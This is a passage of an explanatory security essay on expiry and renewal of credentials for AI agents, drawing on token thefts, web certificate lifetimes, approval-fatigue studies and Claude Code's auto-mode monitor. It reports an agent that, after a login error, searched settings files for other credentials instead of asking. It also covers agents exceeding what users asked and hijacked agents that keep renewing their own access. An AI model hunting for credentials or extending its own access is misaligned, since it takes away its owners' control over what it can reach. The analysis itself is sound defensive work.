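Short-lived access tokens still limit how long revocation takes. A service can check a signed token without contacting the issuer. As AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes* points out, such a token may therefore be impossible to revoke without extra measures. Microsoft's access tokens, for example, can be revoked only in applications that support Continuous Access Evaluation, according to its documentation. In other applications, an owner who cancels a refresh token at noon may have to wait until almost one o'clock for the last access token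 to expire.

In August 2025 attackers used this kind of access in a data theft that Google estimated affected more than 700 organisations. The sales-software firm Salesloft owned Drift, an AI chat product for company websites, and many customers had connected it to their Salesforce databases. The attackers had been in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the OAuth tokens for its customers' connections, reportedly including refresh tokens. From 8 to 18 August they exported data from one customer's Salesforce system after another and searched it for passwords and cloud keys for other systems. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens.

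The customers had given a supplier lasting access, and the supplier kept all the tokens in one place, so nobody had to trick the chat agent. Weekly expiry might have protected customers who no longer used Drift, since nobody would have renewed their connections. It would have helped active customers less, because exporting a database takes less than a week and an attacker inside Drift's own systems could probably have copied the new tokens too.

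Limiting where a token could be used did work. The identity company Okta said that the attackers tried a stolen token on its Salesforce system and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. DPoP, an extension to OAuth, similarly ties a token to a secret key that the app must prove it has. A copied token is useless without the key, even if it hasn't expired, but DPoP would not stop an intruder who can also use the key.

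### When the clock and the task disagree

A token with a fixed lifetime can outlast its task or expire before the task is finished. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe both failures in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. They add that reauthorising an agent mid-task may not restore the original purpose. If the office assistant's token expires while the assistant is waiting for a supplier to confirm a delivery date, the owner may see only a request for another hour of mail access, with nothing to connect it to the delivery.

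An obvious remedy is just-in-time access, which grants a permission only when a task needs it and revokes it when the task ends. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes this for high-stakes work such as healthcare, with human approval where appropriate. For routine work that is easy to undo, it would let trusted agents keep standing permissions. The proposal comes from Google DeepMind researchers and has not yet been tested in an experiment.

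Ordinary OAuth permissions don't fit this model well. A permission such as "read files" does not record which task it is for, so the file server has no way to detect when that task is over. An action that is reasonable at the start of a task also may not be reasonable fifty steps later. Surapani and colleagues want systems to track the state of the task, the time of the last approval and the number of actions so far, as well as the token's age.

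The system also has to work out which permissions a task needs. CAPMAS uses a text-matching model that compares the user's request with descriptions of the available permissions. The model found the complete set about 91 percent of the time in a catalogue of more than 3,100 permissions. For roughly one request in eleven, the agent would therefore start without a permission it needed, and would either fail or have to ask for more.

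AgentCap's one-call tokens avoid much of the conflict. A token can outlast its task by 30 seconds at most, and a long job uses more tokens. But the policy engine will keep issuing them as long as the session is open and the requests satisfy its rules, so something has to close the session when the work is done. Expiry can also interrupt a job. If the token for checking the balance has expired by the time the agent asks to pay, the engine refuses the payment. Under the default settings, that refusal would also lower the trust score to 0.56, which is too low for any payment, so an honest agent could lose the ability to pay bills because it was slow.

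An agent that requests tokens just in time needs a longer-lived credential to request them with. Surapani and colleagues recommend that this credential only prove the agent's identity and carry no authority to act. Someone who steals it can still request tokens, much as with a stolen refresh token, but each request has to pass the policy checks.

An agent's actions can take effect after both its task and its token have ended. Zhou and Zhang describe a message that an agent queues under a valid approval but that goes out after the owner has withdrawn the approval. To prevent this, the system has to check the approval again just before sending. Once a request has reached another company's server, revoking the agent's credential doesn't cancel the request. If the request was to pay a supplier and the connection then fails, the owner may not know whether the payment went through, and a second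 attempt could pay the supplier twice.

### Expiry dates that did not hold

All these designs depend on the service refusing expired tokens and the issuer setting sensible expiry dates. Microsoft has had a serious failure in each of these areas.

In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and links to China, began reading email at more than 20 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. It had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign tokens for consumer accounts, and it used the key to forge tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report, Microsoft replaced these keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the procedure had contributed to a major outage. Microsoft had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. Because of a separate flaw, its business email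 service also accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. The State Department noticed the intrusion about a month after it began.

Short token lifetimes give no protection against a stolen signing key, because whoever holds the key can write any expiry date into a token. The key needs an expiry date too, and every service that checks signatures has to enforce it. If Microsoft's services had stopped accepting the 2016 key in 2021, the forged tokens would have failed. The same applies to AgentCap, where a stolen engine key would let an attacker sign tokens for any agent and any payment.

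In the other failure, Microsoft's AI researchers shared training data on GitHub through a web address containing an Azure storage token. The token, first published in July 2020, was set to expire on 5 October 2021. The day after it expired, someone replaced it with one valid until 6 October 2051. The security company Wiz found the link in June 2023 and discovered that it gave access to the whole storage account, which held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages. Anyone with the link could also change or delete the files. Microsoft cancelled the token two days after Wiz reported it.

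The original limit took effect on time and would have closed the account more than 20 months earlier. It presumably also broke a download link that people were using, and a 30-year extension prevented that from happening again. The storage service could have ruled out such a long extension by enforcing a maximum lifetime. But the public had a good reason to want the training data for years, and a read-only token limited to that folder could have stayed valid until 2051 without doing much harm.

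### Official advice

The US standards agency NIST began work on credentials for agents with a request for views, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Its most direct advice so far is in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post that draws on the replies. The post warns against giving agents long-lived keys and tokens, which often end up unprotected in configuration files and logs. Because many agents exist only briefly, NIST says their credentials and permissions should be just as short-lived. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity instead of its user's password, limiting tokens to particular services and actions, and using DPoP to guard against token theft. It argues that existing standards such as OAuth already make most of this possible. It cautions against relying on constant requests for human approval, since users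 learn to click "allow" without reading.

In September 2026, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA completed broader guidance for federal agencies and their cloud providers on how to issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). The earlier draft bears directly on the Storm-0558 failure because it suggested replacing signing keys automatically and having a way to revoke individual tokens (Łaskawiec, 2026, *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*). CISA and partner agencies have also published advice specifically on agents, which calls for each agent to have a distinct identity, tightly limited privileges and continuous verification, according to the trade outlet Enterprise Security Tech.

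NIST's August post does not give a maximum lifetime for an agent's credential. A firm that follows it will avoid permanent keys but still has to choose a lifetime, whether 30 seconds, an hour or a week.

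## What shorter web certificates have shown

Website operators faced the same choice of lifetime long before owners of AI agents did. Every secure website has a certificate with an expiry date. The maximum lifetime has fallen from five years to 200 days and is due to fall to 47 days in 2029. Certificate issuers and browser makers have argued about these cuts in public, and researchers have measured some of the effects, so there is more evidence about expiry for web certificates than for agents.

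### What a certificate attests

A certificate is a signed record that links a domain name, such as example.com, to a public key. The site's server holds the matching private key and uses it to prove to each visitor's browser that it is the real example.com.

Certificate authorities issue web certificates after confirming that the applicant controls the domain. The authority usually sends the applicant a random number, the applicant publishes it on the site or in the domain's address records, and the authority looks for it there (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, *Stale TLS Certificates*, 2023). For more than 85 percent of web certificates, the authority checks only domain control.

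Someone who copies a website's private key can impersonate the site to any visitor whose connection they can intercept, such as on a public Wi-Fi network. Unlike changing a stolen password, getting a new certificate with a new key doesn't stop the attacker, because the old certificate remains valid until it expires.

An outsider can also end up with a valid key without stealing one. A person who sells a domain still has the key to its old certificate. Many site owners also let a hosting company or a content delivery network (a company that serves a site's pages from its own machines) manage their certificates, and that company holds the private key. These companies typically don't revoke the certificate when a customer leaves, according to *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025), so they can still impersonate the former customer's site until the certificate expires.

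### Why revocation often fails

An owner who discovers a theft is supposed to tell the certificate authority, which in some circumstances must revoke the certificate within 24 hours. The authority adds it to a public list of revoked certificates, or reports it as revoked through an online service that browsers can query. A browser that checks either one will refuse the connection.

Often nobody tells the certificate authority that a key has leaked. In *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026) searched public certificate logs for matches to 945,560 leaked private keys. They matched 42,690, which had leaked through the code-sharing sites GitHub and Docker Hub. In September 2025, 2,622 of those keys still had a valid certificate, and about a fifth of the ones from GitHub had been public for two years or more. Authorities had revoked only 80 of the certificates and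 had recorded a compromised key as the reason for three. The researchers emailed more than 4,300 warnings to the owners and received 54 replies.

Even when an authority revokes a certificate, a browser may still accept it. In 2023, Ma and colleagues reported that Chrome and Edge did not check ordinary site certificates for revocation. Firefox and Safari did, but they often connected anyway if the check got no answer. Anyone who can intercept a visitor's connection can also block that answer, so the check is almost useless against the attacker it is meant to stop.

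Browser makers skipped the check because each online query adds a delay, which Ferry and colleagues put at 100 to 300 milliseconds, and travels unencrypted, so an eavesdropper can see which sites a person visits. Let's Encrypt, an authority that issues free certificates, shut down its query service in August 2025.

Revocation has improved since the 2023 study. Firefox now downloads a compact record of revoked certificates, about 300 kilobytes a day. Chrome gets a much shorter list limited to high-risk cases. But when Ma and colleagues looked, much of the software that programs use to call one another's services still didn't check for revocation by default. Agents' tools often connect this way.

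Expiry needs far less cooperation. The browser compares the date in the certificate with its own clock, and an attacker can't prevent this check by blocking a message.

### From five years to 47 days

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the maximum lifetime of web certificates. Its first rules allowed 60 months, and in 2017 it adopted a limit of 825 days. Two years later Google proposed a limit of about one year. All seven members on the browser side voted for the proposal, *Ballot SC022v2*, but the certificate authorities rejected it by 20 votes to 11. In September 2020 the browser makers began enforcing a limit of 398 days in their browsers anyway.

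The next cut met no such resistance. In April 2025, 25 authorities voted for the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), five abstained and none opposed it. Apple, which had proposed it, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour. UW–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate*, a guide for the university's staff, gives the exact dates:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | 398 days |
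| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The ballot also limits how long an authority can rely on an earlier check of who controls a domain, a period that will eventually fall from 398 days to 10. Under the old limits, an authority could issue a certificate more than a year after last checking the domain, and that certificate could stay valid for another 398 days. A former owner's hosting company could therefore hold a valid certificate almost 800 days after the last check. Under the final limits, the maximum is 57 days.

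The ballot's sponsors argued that a certificate is accurate on the day of issue and becomes less reliable as domains and keys change hands. Shorter lifetimes also limit the damage when an authority issues a certificate it shouldn't have, and they let the web move more quickly to new cryptography if someone finds a weakness in the old. The sponsors considered revocation too slow and unreliable to be enough on its own, but called the enforcement of expiry dates "incredibly reliable". They also expected the change to push site owners to automate renewals.

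Some certificate authorities had doubted that the benefit justified the burden. In *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested* (2024), Apple's Clint Wilson asked for comments on the draft. In the discussion that followed, Dimitris Zacharopoulos of the Greek authority HARICA argued that a domain owner who hires a content delivery network accepts the risk that it will misuse the key, and that a malicious company would do its damage within days, before even a short certificate expired. Zacharopoulos wanted to reduce the maximum lifetime no further than 100 days. Ryan Dickson of Google replied that someone who buys a domain hasn't accepted that risk, because they have no relationship with the previous owner's network and wouldn't expect it to hold a key for their site.

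Roman Fischer of the Swiss authority SwissSign asked which incidents a 47-day limit would have prevented. Henry Birge-Lee, who had studied real attacks, gave the best answer. Birge-Lee had seen attackers obtain a fraudulent certificate and use it more than once on the same victim. Most of the certificates in these attacks expired without anyone revoking them. Attackers also often lose their servers and accounts, so having to pass a new domain check could shut them out. However, the repeat attacks Birge-Lee described came within several days of the first, so a 47-day limit would not have stopped them. Birge-Lee added that such attacks are hard to see from outside, so the known cases may not be typical. That is a fair reason for caution, but the argument for 47 days is still mostly that it gives attackers less opportunity, with few known attacks to support it. HARICA and SwissSign both eventually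 voted for the ballot.

### How much exposure shorter lifetimes remove

The debate drew heavily on the study by Ma and colleagues. They call a certificate stale if it is still valid but its contents are no longer true, and they looked for stale certificates that left an outsider with a working key. They combined about five billion certificates from public logs with revocation lists, domain registration records and daily scans of address records. To estimate the effect of shorter limits, they gave every stale certificate that exceeded a given limit an earlier expiry date and counted the days of staleness that remained.

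| How an outsider came to hold a valid key | New stale certificates per day | Fall in stale days, 215-day limit | 90-day limit | 45-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or exposed key | 493 | 44.3% | 75.2% | 89.6% |
| Domain changed owner | 2,593 | 35.8% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Site left Cloudflare's managed service | 9,495 | 45.3% | 75.3% | 97.7% |

For stolen keys, cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 90, a 77 percent reduction, reduced stale days almost in proportion, by 75 percent. The number of stale certificates hardly changed, because only 1 percent of the key compromises happened more than 90 days after issue. Almost none of the certificates would have expired before the theft, but the stolen keys would have been usable for less time. For domains that changed owner, 56 percent of the stale certificates would have expired before the sale. That is an upper bound,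 because it assumes that the old owner would not have renewed in the meantime.

The figures for stolen keys have two weaknesses. More than 65 percent of the recorded compromises came from a single breach at the hosting company GoDaddy in late 2021. The data also include only compromises that led to revocations, so they omit unreported thefts, for which expiry matters most. The paper is also inconsistent about the overall benefit, since its introduction gives a 29 to 67 percent reduction in stale days for a 90-day limit, well below the figures in its results.

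Outside simulation, the cut to 398 days in 2020 brought no clear improvement. The longest periods of staleness after a domain changed owner had already shortened after 2018, before the new limit. The average period rose between 2019 and 2020, then stayed level into 2021. This is weak evidence in either direction, because the registration data end in July 2021, only ten months after the new limit, when many older 825-day certificates were still valid.

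In a summary for the Internet Society, one of the researchers wrote that they could not tell whether anyone had exploited the vulnerable domains. In a random sample of 100,000 domains that had changed owners, about 1 percent were linked to malware or malicious web addresses at a time when the previous owner controlled a stale certificate. Some of the people holding these keys were therefore probably criminals, but that doesn't mean they used the keys.

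Ferry and colleagues have newer data on how exposures end. When owners failed to respond, the researchers reported 2,193 certificates directly to the certificate authorities. By January 2026, 484 of the 2,622 certificates they tracked were recorded as revoked and 1,534 as expired. About three times as many were therefore recorded as expired as revoked, even after an unusually determined effort to get them revoked. The tool checked for expiry first, so some of the expired certificates may also have been revoked.

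However, a thief who has a site's key can keep impersonating the site through any number of renewals if each new certificate uses the same key. Ferry and colleagues found the same leaked key in 4,614 certificates issued over three years. Ayrey and Leon, of Truffle Security, found that some widely used software reuses keys across certificates by design. The estimates by Ma and colleagues do not account for key reuse. Renewing an agent's mailbox access by extending the expiry date on the same secret would have the same flaw.

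### Six-day certificates

Some site owners can already get certificates that last much less than 47 days. In January 2026 Let's Encrypt made 160-hour certificates, which last just over six days, available to everyone. The short lifetime is optional except for certificates that identify a server by its numerical address instead of a domain name, where it is required because those addresses change hands more often. Let's Encrypt's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* states that there is no plan to make six-day certificates the default. Google Trust Services lets customers choose a lifetime in days, and Ristić (2026), in *Let's Encrypt's Six-Day Certificates Generally Available*, reports a minimum of one day.

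Most customers have stayed with longer lifetimes. As of July 2026, the vast majority of Let's Encrypt certificates still lasted 90 days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. The default will drop to 64 days on 10 February 2027 and to 45 days on 16 February 2028, according to heise online's *Web PKI*. Nearly all Let's Encrypt users will therefore have certificate lifetimes below the Forum's final limit a year before it applies.

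A shorter lifetime leaves less time to recover from a failed renewal. Ristić compares a 90-day certificate, which a program typically renews after 60 days, with a six-day certificate renewed after about four. If the program tries once a day, it has about thirty chances to renew the 90-day certificate before the site goes down, but about three for the six-day one. The six-day certificate also needs fifteen times as many renewals.

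If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of failing, independently of the others, three failures in a row would happen once in a thousand renewals. With about 90 renewals a year, a site would have roughly a 9 percent chance of an outage each year, while thirty failures in a row would practically never happen. Real failures are rarely independent, since a wrong password or a changed setting will make every attempt fail until someone corrects it. Shorter certificates mainly leave the owner less time to notice and repair the fault, so Ristić expects that operators of six-day certificates will need staff working at weekends.

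Several faults in November 2026 show why that time matters. Pingoru tracks companies' status reports, and its *Service outage* (2026) lists major problems with issuing certificates at the certificate authority ZeroSSL on 1 and 15 November, and with ZeroSSL's free automated service on 7 November. On 11 November, Cloudflare's *SSL Certificate Provisioning Issue* (2026) advised customers to pause some certificate deployments. Certificates already in use kept working, so customers could wait unless their certificates were about to expire.

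Shortening lifetimes without automation is not practical. Let's Encrypt advises against renewing by hand, and warns that programs set to renew every 60 days will no longer be enough. With a 45-day certificate, such a program would leave a site without a valid certificate for 15 days out of every 60. Feisty Duck, which publishes Ristić's newsletter, expects that some older equipment will have to be replaced or put behind a separate server that handles certificates. For sites that have already automated, shorter lifetimes may add little work. The security researcher Scott Helme, quoted in Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates*, found that going from 90 days to six "really doesn't change anything at all".

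### Outages since the 200-day limit

Expired certificates were taking services offline well before the latest cuts to their maximum lifetime. In 2019, supporters of a one-year limit blamed some of these outages on long lifetimes, arguing that people who replace a certificate every two years forget how or when to do it.

It is too early to tell whether the 200-day limit has made outages more or less common. A certificate issued for the full 200 days on 15 March 2026 expired on 1 October, so the first outages caused by such certificates expiring could not have happened until then. Certificates issued for 398 days just before the limit took effect will last until April 2027.

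The largest recent outage with a possible link to expiry falls outside that period. On 31 August 2026 a failure at Microsoft disrupted email for millions of users worldwide, as dpa-AFX's *Weltweite Störung bei Microsoft Outlook legt E-Mail lahm* (2026) reported. It also affected Teams, OneDrive and other services. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) published an error message that a reader saw when trying to change a customer's account. The message mentioned an expired certificate, apparently one that Microsoft used internally. Microsoft blamed a problem with a core authentication configuration, according to Inside IT's *Weltweite Störung bei Microsoft-Diensten* (2026). That explanation is compatible with an expired certificate but doesn't confirm it. The Forum's rules cover certificates for servers on the public internet, so they probably would not have applied to this one.

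On 14 October, Anodot, which monitors companies' data for anomalies, had a critical incident that affected its data collection and user interface. Pingoru's *Expired Certs* (2026) gives the cause in its title but does not give the certificates' lifetimes. Eight days later, some customers of the messaging service PubNub may have had trouble connecting after an error in updating certificates, according to Pingoru's *Certificate Issue Causing Potential Connection Issues* (2026). The fault there was in the renewal itself, and shorter lifetimes will make renewals more frequent.

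A site can also keep using its old certificate after a renewal, because many web servers read the certificate only when they start or reload. On 30 November a post on the forum Hacker News reported that an expired certificate had cut off British Airways' in-flight Wi-Fi. 12happy's *Certificate renewed but still expired?* (2026) notes that the cause is unknown, but that one commenter found a certificate for the service issued on 25 October and suspected that the airline had renewed in time but never reloaded the server.

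Relying on revocation also has drawbacks. In October 2026 GoDaddy revoked more than 400,000 certificates over a compliance problem, according to a notice from one affected customer in Pingoru's *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked* (2026). Nobody had stolen a key, but the customer had to obtain and install a replacement at once. An owner with automated renewal is much better prepared for a sudden replacement, which supports the ballot sponsors' argument that short lifetimes make the whole system easier to repair.

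### How far the comparison with agents holds

Renewing a web certificate requires proving control of the domain again. A thief who copied the old key can't do that, and neither can a hosting company whose customer has left. Experience with web certificates therefore supports time limits on agents' credentials when an outsider has copied one, or when an agent or supplier has kept access that its owner no longer wants it to have.

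The renewal check does not cover how the holder behaves. A criminal who registers a domain for a fake bank can renew its certificate every six days as easily as once a year, because the criminal controls the domain. Similarly, a misaligned agent is the rightful holder of its credentials and would pass any test of identity. So would an agent that is following instructions from a malicious email. Renewal guards against either agent only if it includes a review of what the agent has been doing, and certificate authorities have little experience with such reviews.

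The 47-day limit doesn't carry over to agents either. Wilson arrived at it by adding a 31-day month, half of a 30-day month and one spare day, which allows for 45-day certificates renewed every 30 days. The figure is convenient for people who run websites and isn't based on any estimate of theft rates or damage. A stolen certificate key is also harder to exploit than a stolen mailbox credential, because the thief has to intercept a visitor's connection to use the key. A mailbox credential may work from anywhere and expose years of messages in minutes, so agent owners have reason to choose lifetimes much shorter than 47 days for such access.

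Enforcement is also easier on the web. A few browser makers could impose the 398-day limit on every site by having their browsers reject longer certificates. The mail server can likewise enforce a time limit on the office assistant's mailbox access, but no outside party checks the date on a memory or a standing instruction. Certificates are also grants, so when one expires by mistake, the site goes offline and its owner soon hears about it. If a restriction expired by mistake, the owner would get no such signal.

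## Renewal, and who decides what is extended

Expiry limits damage only if someone or something can refuse the renewal. The earlier estimate of 3.5 days' average exposure for a seven-day credential depends on the first expiry shutting the intruder out. That is a reasonable assumption for a thief who copied an old credential and can't get the new one, but it is wrong for an outsider who steers the office assistant itself, because the mail server gives the assistant each new credential.

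### The chance of a refusal

Let p be the probability that a renewal catches a compromise and ends the access. A compromise that begins at a random moment lasts T/2 days on average before the first renewal. It then gets through with probability 1 − p and lasts another T days, and the same happens at every later renewal. On average it gets through 1/p − 1 renewals before one catches it, so the mean exposure is

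T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

If every renewal catches the compromise, p is 1 and the mean exposure is T/2, as before. If only one in ten does, a seven-day lifetime gives a mean exposure of 66.5 days, and about 35 percent of compromises would survive ten renewals and last more than ten weeks.

An owner might respond by halving the lifetime to 3.5 days. If p stays at 0.1, the mean exposure also halves, to about 33 days. But the reviewer now has twice as many requests to consider. If the extra work tires the reviewer and p drops to 0.05, the mean is 68 days, and the owner has doubled the number of renewals without reducing exposure. When p is small, exposure is close to T/p, so a shorter lifetime helps only if p falls by a smaller proportion than T does. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 while keeping the seven-day lifetime would cut the mean to 31.5 days without any extra renewals.

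The formula assumes that each renewal is an independent chance to catch the problem, which is optimistic. A reviewer who saw nothing wrong last week will probably see nothing wrong this week if the request looks the same. A check might catch nine kinds of compromise at the first renewal but never catch a tenth, which would then last until something else ended it. An owner can guard against this by setting a final date that no renewal can move, after which someone has to set up the access again from scratch.

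### Agent, program or person

If the agent renews its own access, p is zero for a hijacked agent, and the formula gives no limit. Self-renewal is still useful for cleaning up after agents that have crashed or that nobody runs any more, because they stop requesting renewal. Refresh tokens work in much the same way.

An agent that can't renew its own access may still look for a way around the limit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error partway through a task. With no attacker involved, it began searching settings files for other credentials instead of asking for permission. An office assistant whose mailbox access lapses on Friday could do the same if it can read a file containing the owner's password.

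A program can renew an AI agent's access after a check, but it has to check the agent's behaviour as well as its identity. A hijacked agent would still pass an identity test, such as the one in automated certificate renewal.

A person can notice something no rule anticipated, such as that the firm stopped dealing with a supplier in June but the assistant is still writing to it. This only works if the person is paying attention and the request contains enough information.

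### How often people refuse

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post put the figure at 93 percent. These prompts are for single actions, not renewals, but both require busy people to answer similar yes-or-no questions repeatedly.

A careful reviewer may still approve nearly every request when bad requests are rare. In the office example, a compromise happens once in a thousand days, so with weekly renewals only about one request in 143 would be the first after a compromise. A reviewer who approved everything would be right more than 99 percent of the time. The quality of review therefore depends on how often people catch the bad requests.

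Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, a larger drop than in the halving example. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so people protecting their own code might do better. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and the command was not subtle, which may have made them more likely to refuse.

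Developers describe a similar drift in their own habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures unless careful reading often fails. The interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggest that attention fades because repeated success makes checking seem less worthwhile. One participant became more careful again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

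*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code for up to seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on the code fell by 22 percent between the reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone. But the agents' code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality, so some of the change could be justified trust.

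Prompting users less often does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

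The rule-writers saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but they stopped only 40 percent of the unrequested actions, while the group that decided everything case by case stopped 60 percent. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They then approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40 percent in the other group. In a third group, a model screened the actions and referred all seven unrequested ones to the participants, who let 46 percent through, so an action can still be approved after a check catches it. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rule-writing group, so the comparison is not fully randomised, but it gives little support to the idea that people decide well once they have fewer decisions.

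By June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Choosing "always allow" in effect renews a permission indefinitely, with no later chance to refuse. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that such options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the system trusts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

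### Handing the decision to a program

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from users. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in "auto mode" unless the user had chosen otherwise. In this mode, a separate model reviews the riskier actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands given to the paid testers, and its success rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

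Put into the renewal formula, these catch rates give very different exposures for a seven-day lifetime:

| Who or what checks the renewal | p | Mean exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 0 | No limit |
| A tester after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | 137 days |
| The average tester | 0.136 | 48 days |
| A tester early in a session | 0.17 | 38 days |
| Anthropic's automated check | 0.89 | 4.4 days |
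| A check that never misses | 1 | 3.5 days |

The comparison is only illustrative, because a dangerous command is visible in the prompt, while a request to renew mailbox access looks the same whether or not someone has hijacked the assistant. The 89 percent figure also comes from the company that sells the product. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, the check missed 17 percent.

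In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, sometimes because the user had approved something similar earlier. A renewal program that counts past approvals as evidence would make the same mistake every week. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

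Anthropic does not recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. A firm could let a program renew the assistant's access to a shared calendar but have a person decide whether to renew its access to the bank account. With fewer requests to review, that person has a better chance of staying alert, though Yan's results are a reason not to count on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. It also recommends choosing a reviewer who does not benefit from the work under review. A salesperson whose bonus depends on an agent's emails, for example, has a reason to renew its access to the mailbox.

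### Forced password changes

The strongest evidence against routine expiry comes from passwords. For decades, many organisations made staff change their passwords every few months so that anyone who had stolen one would lose access. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested this reasoning on old accounts from the University of North Carolina, which had required a change every three months.

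The researchers recovered as many passwords as they could from stored scrambled copies, then wrote a program that tried small changes to a user's old password, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". An attacker with unlimited guesses, for instance against a stolen encrypted file, would have found a later password for 41 percent of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. An attacker limited to guessing on the login page would have got into 17 percent of accounts with fewer than five guesses on average. The study covered only 7,752 accounts for which the researchers had already cracked a password, so it probably under-represents people with very strong passwords.

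If the chance of guessing the replacement is 41 percent, p in the renewal formula is 0.59, and a 90-day password has a mean exposure of about 108 days instead of 45. The true figure is probably higher, because users tend to repeat their habits. Among users who had already altered an old password in one of these simple ways, the same method found a later password for 63 percent.

Expiry also does little against an attacker who has no password and must guess. Suppose the owner picks passwords at random and the attacker can make as many guesses as there are possible passwords. If the password never changes, the attacker is certain to find it. Changing it once, halfway through, lowers the chance to 75 percent. Changing it after every guess would lower the chance only to about 63 percent (1 − 1/e). Adding one random character would help far more, because it multiplies the number of possible passwords.

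These small gains must be weighed against the burden on users. CESG, then the British government's information security authority, advised against regular password expiry in 2015, arguing that the usual case for it ignored this burden. In the United States, NIST had recommended against routine changes for some years before making this a firm rule in 2025. Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, services must not make users change passwords periodically, but must force a change when there is evidence of a compromise.

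NIST also advises short-lived credentials for agents, and the two positions are consistent. People have to remember their passwords, so they choose new ones that resemble the old ones. An agent doesn't have to memorise its token, so a server can generate each one at random. The old token then gives no clue to the next, and frequent replacement doesn't make the token weaker. A token with 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

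The password studies are therefore poor evidence against short-lived tokens, but they do show what happens when a renewal fails to separate an attacker from the owner. An attacker who has stolen a password can work out its replacement. Random tokens prevent that guessing, but an attacker who has hijacked an agent doesn't need to guess, because the server sends the new token to the agent.

### Removing what nobody uses

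Android phones avoid most renewal requests by waiting until someone needs the access again. Since Android 11, released in 2020, the system has automatically withdrawn sensitive permissions, such as location, camera and contacts, from apps that the owner has not used for a few months. If the owner later opens the app and it needs the camera, it has to ask again. Owners can exempt individual apps.

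Removing unused permissions and asking again when one is needed lets people decide at a better moment than a scheduled review does. Someone who has just opened a parking app knows why it needs their location, whereas a monthly list of 40 apps and their permissions is easy to approve all at once. Permissions that nobody misses lapse without anyone having to review them. If the office assistant holds 20 permissions and uses five, removing the idle ones would cut a reviewer's weekly list by three quarters.

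The method protects against forgotten access but not active misuse, because an intruder who reads the mailbox every day keeps the permission in use. A few months is also a long time for a credential that can expose years of email, so an agent's owner would want a much shorter limit. Asking again is easy when the owner is present, but an assistant that works overnight may lose access it needs while nobody is awake to restore it.

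### What a renewal check could examine

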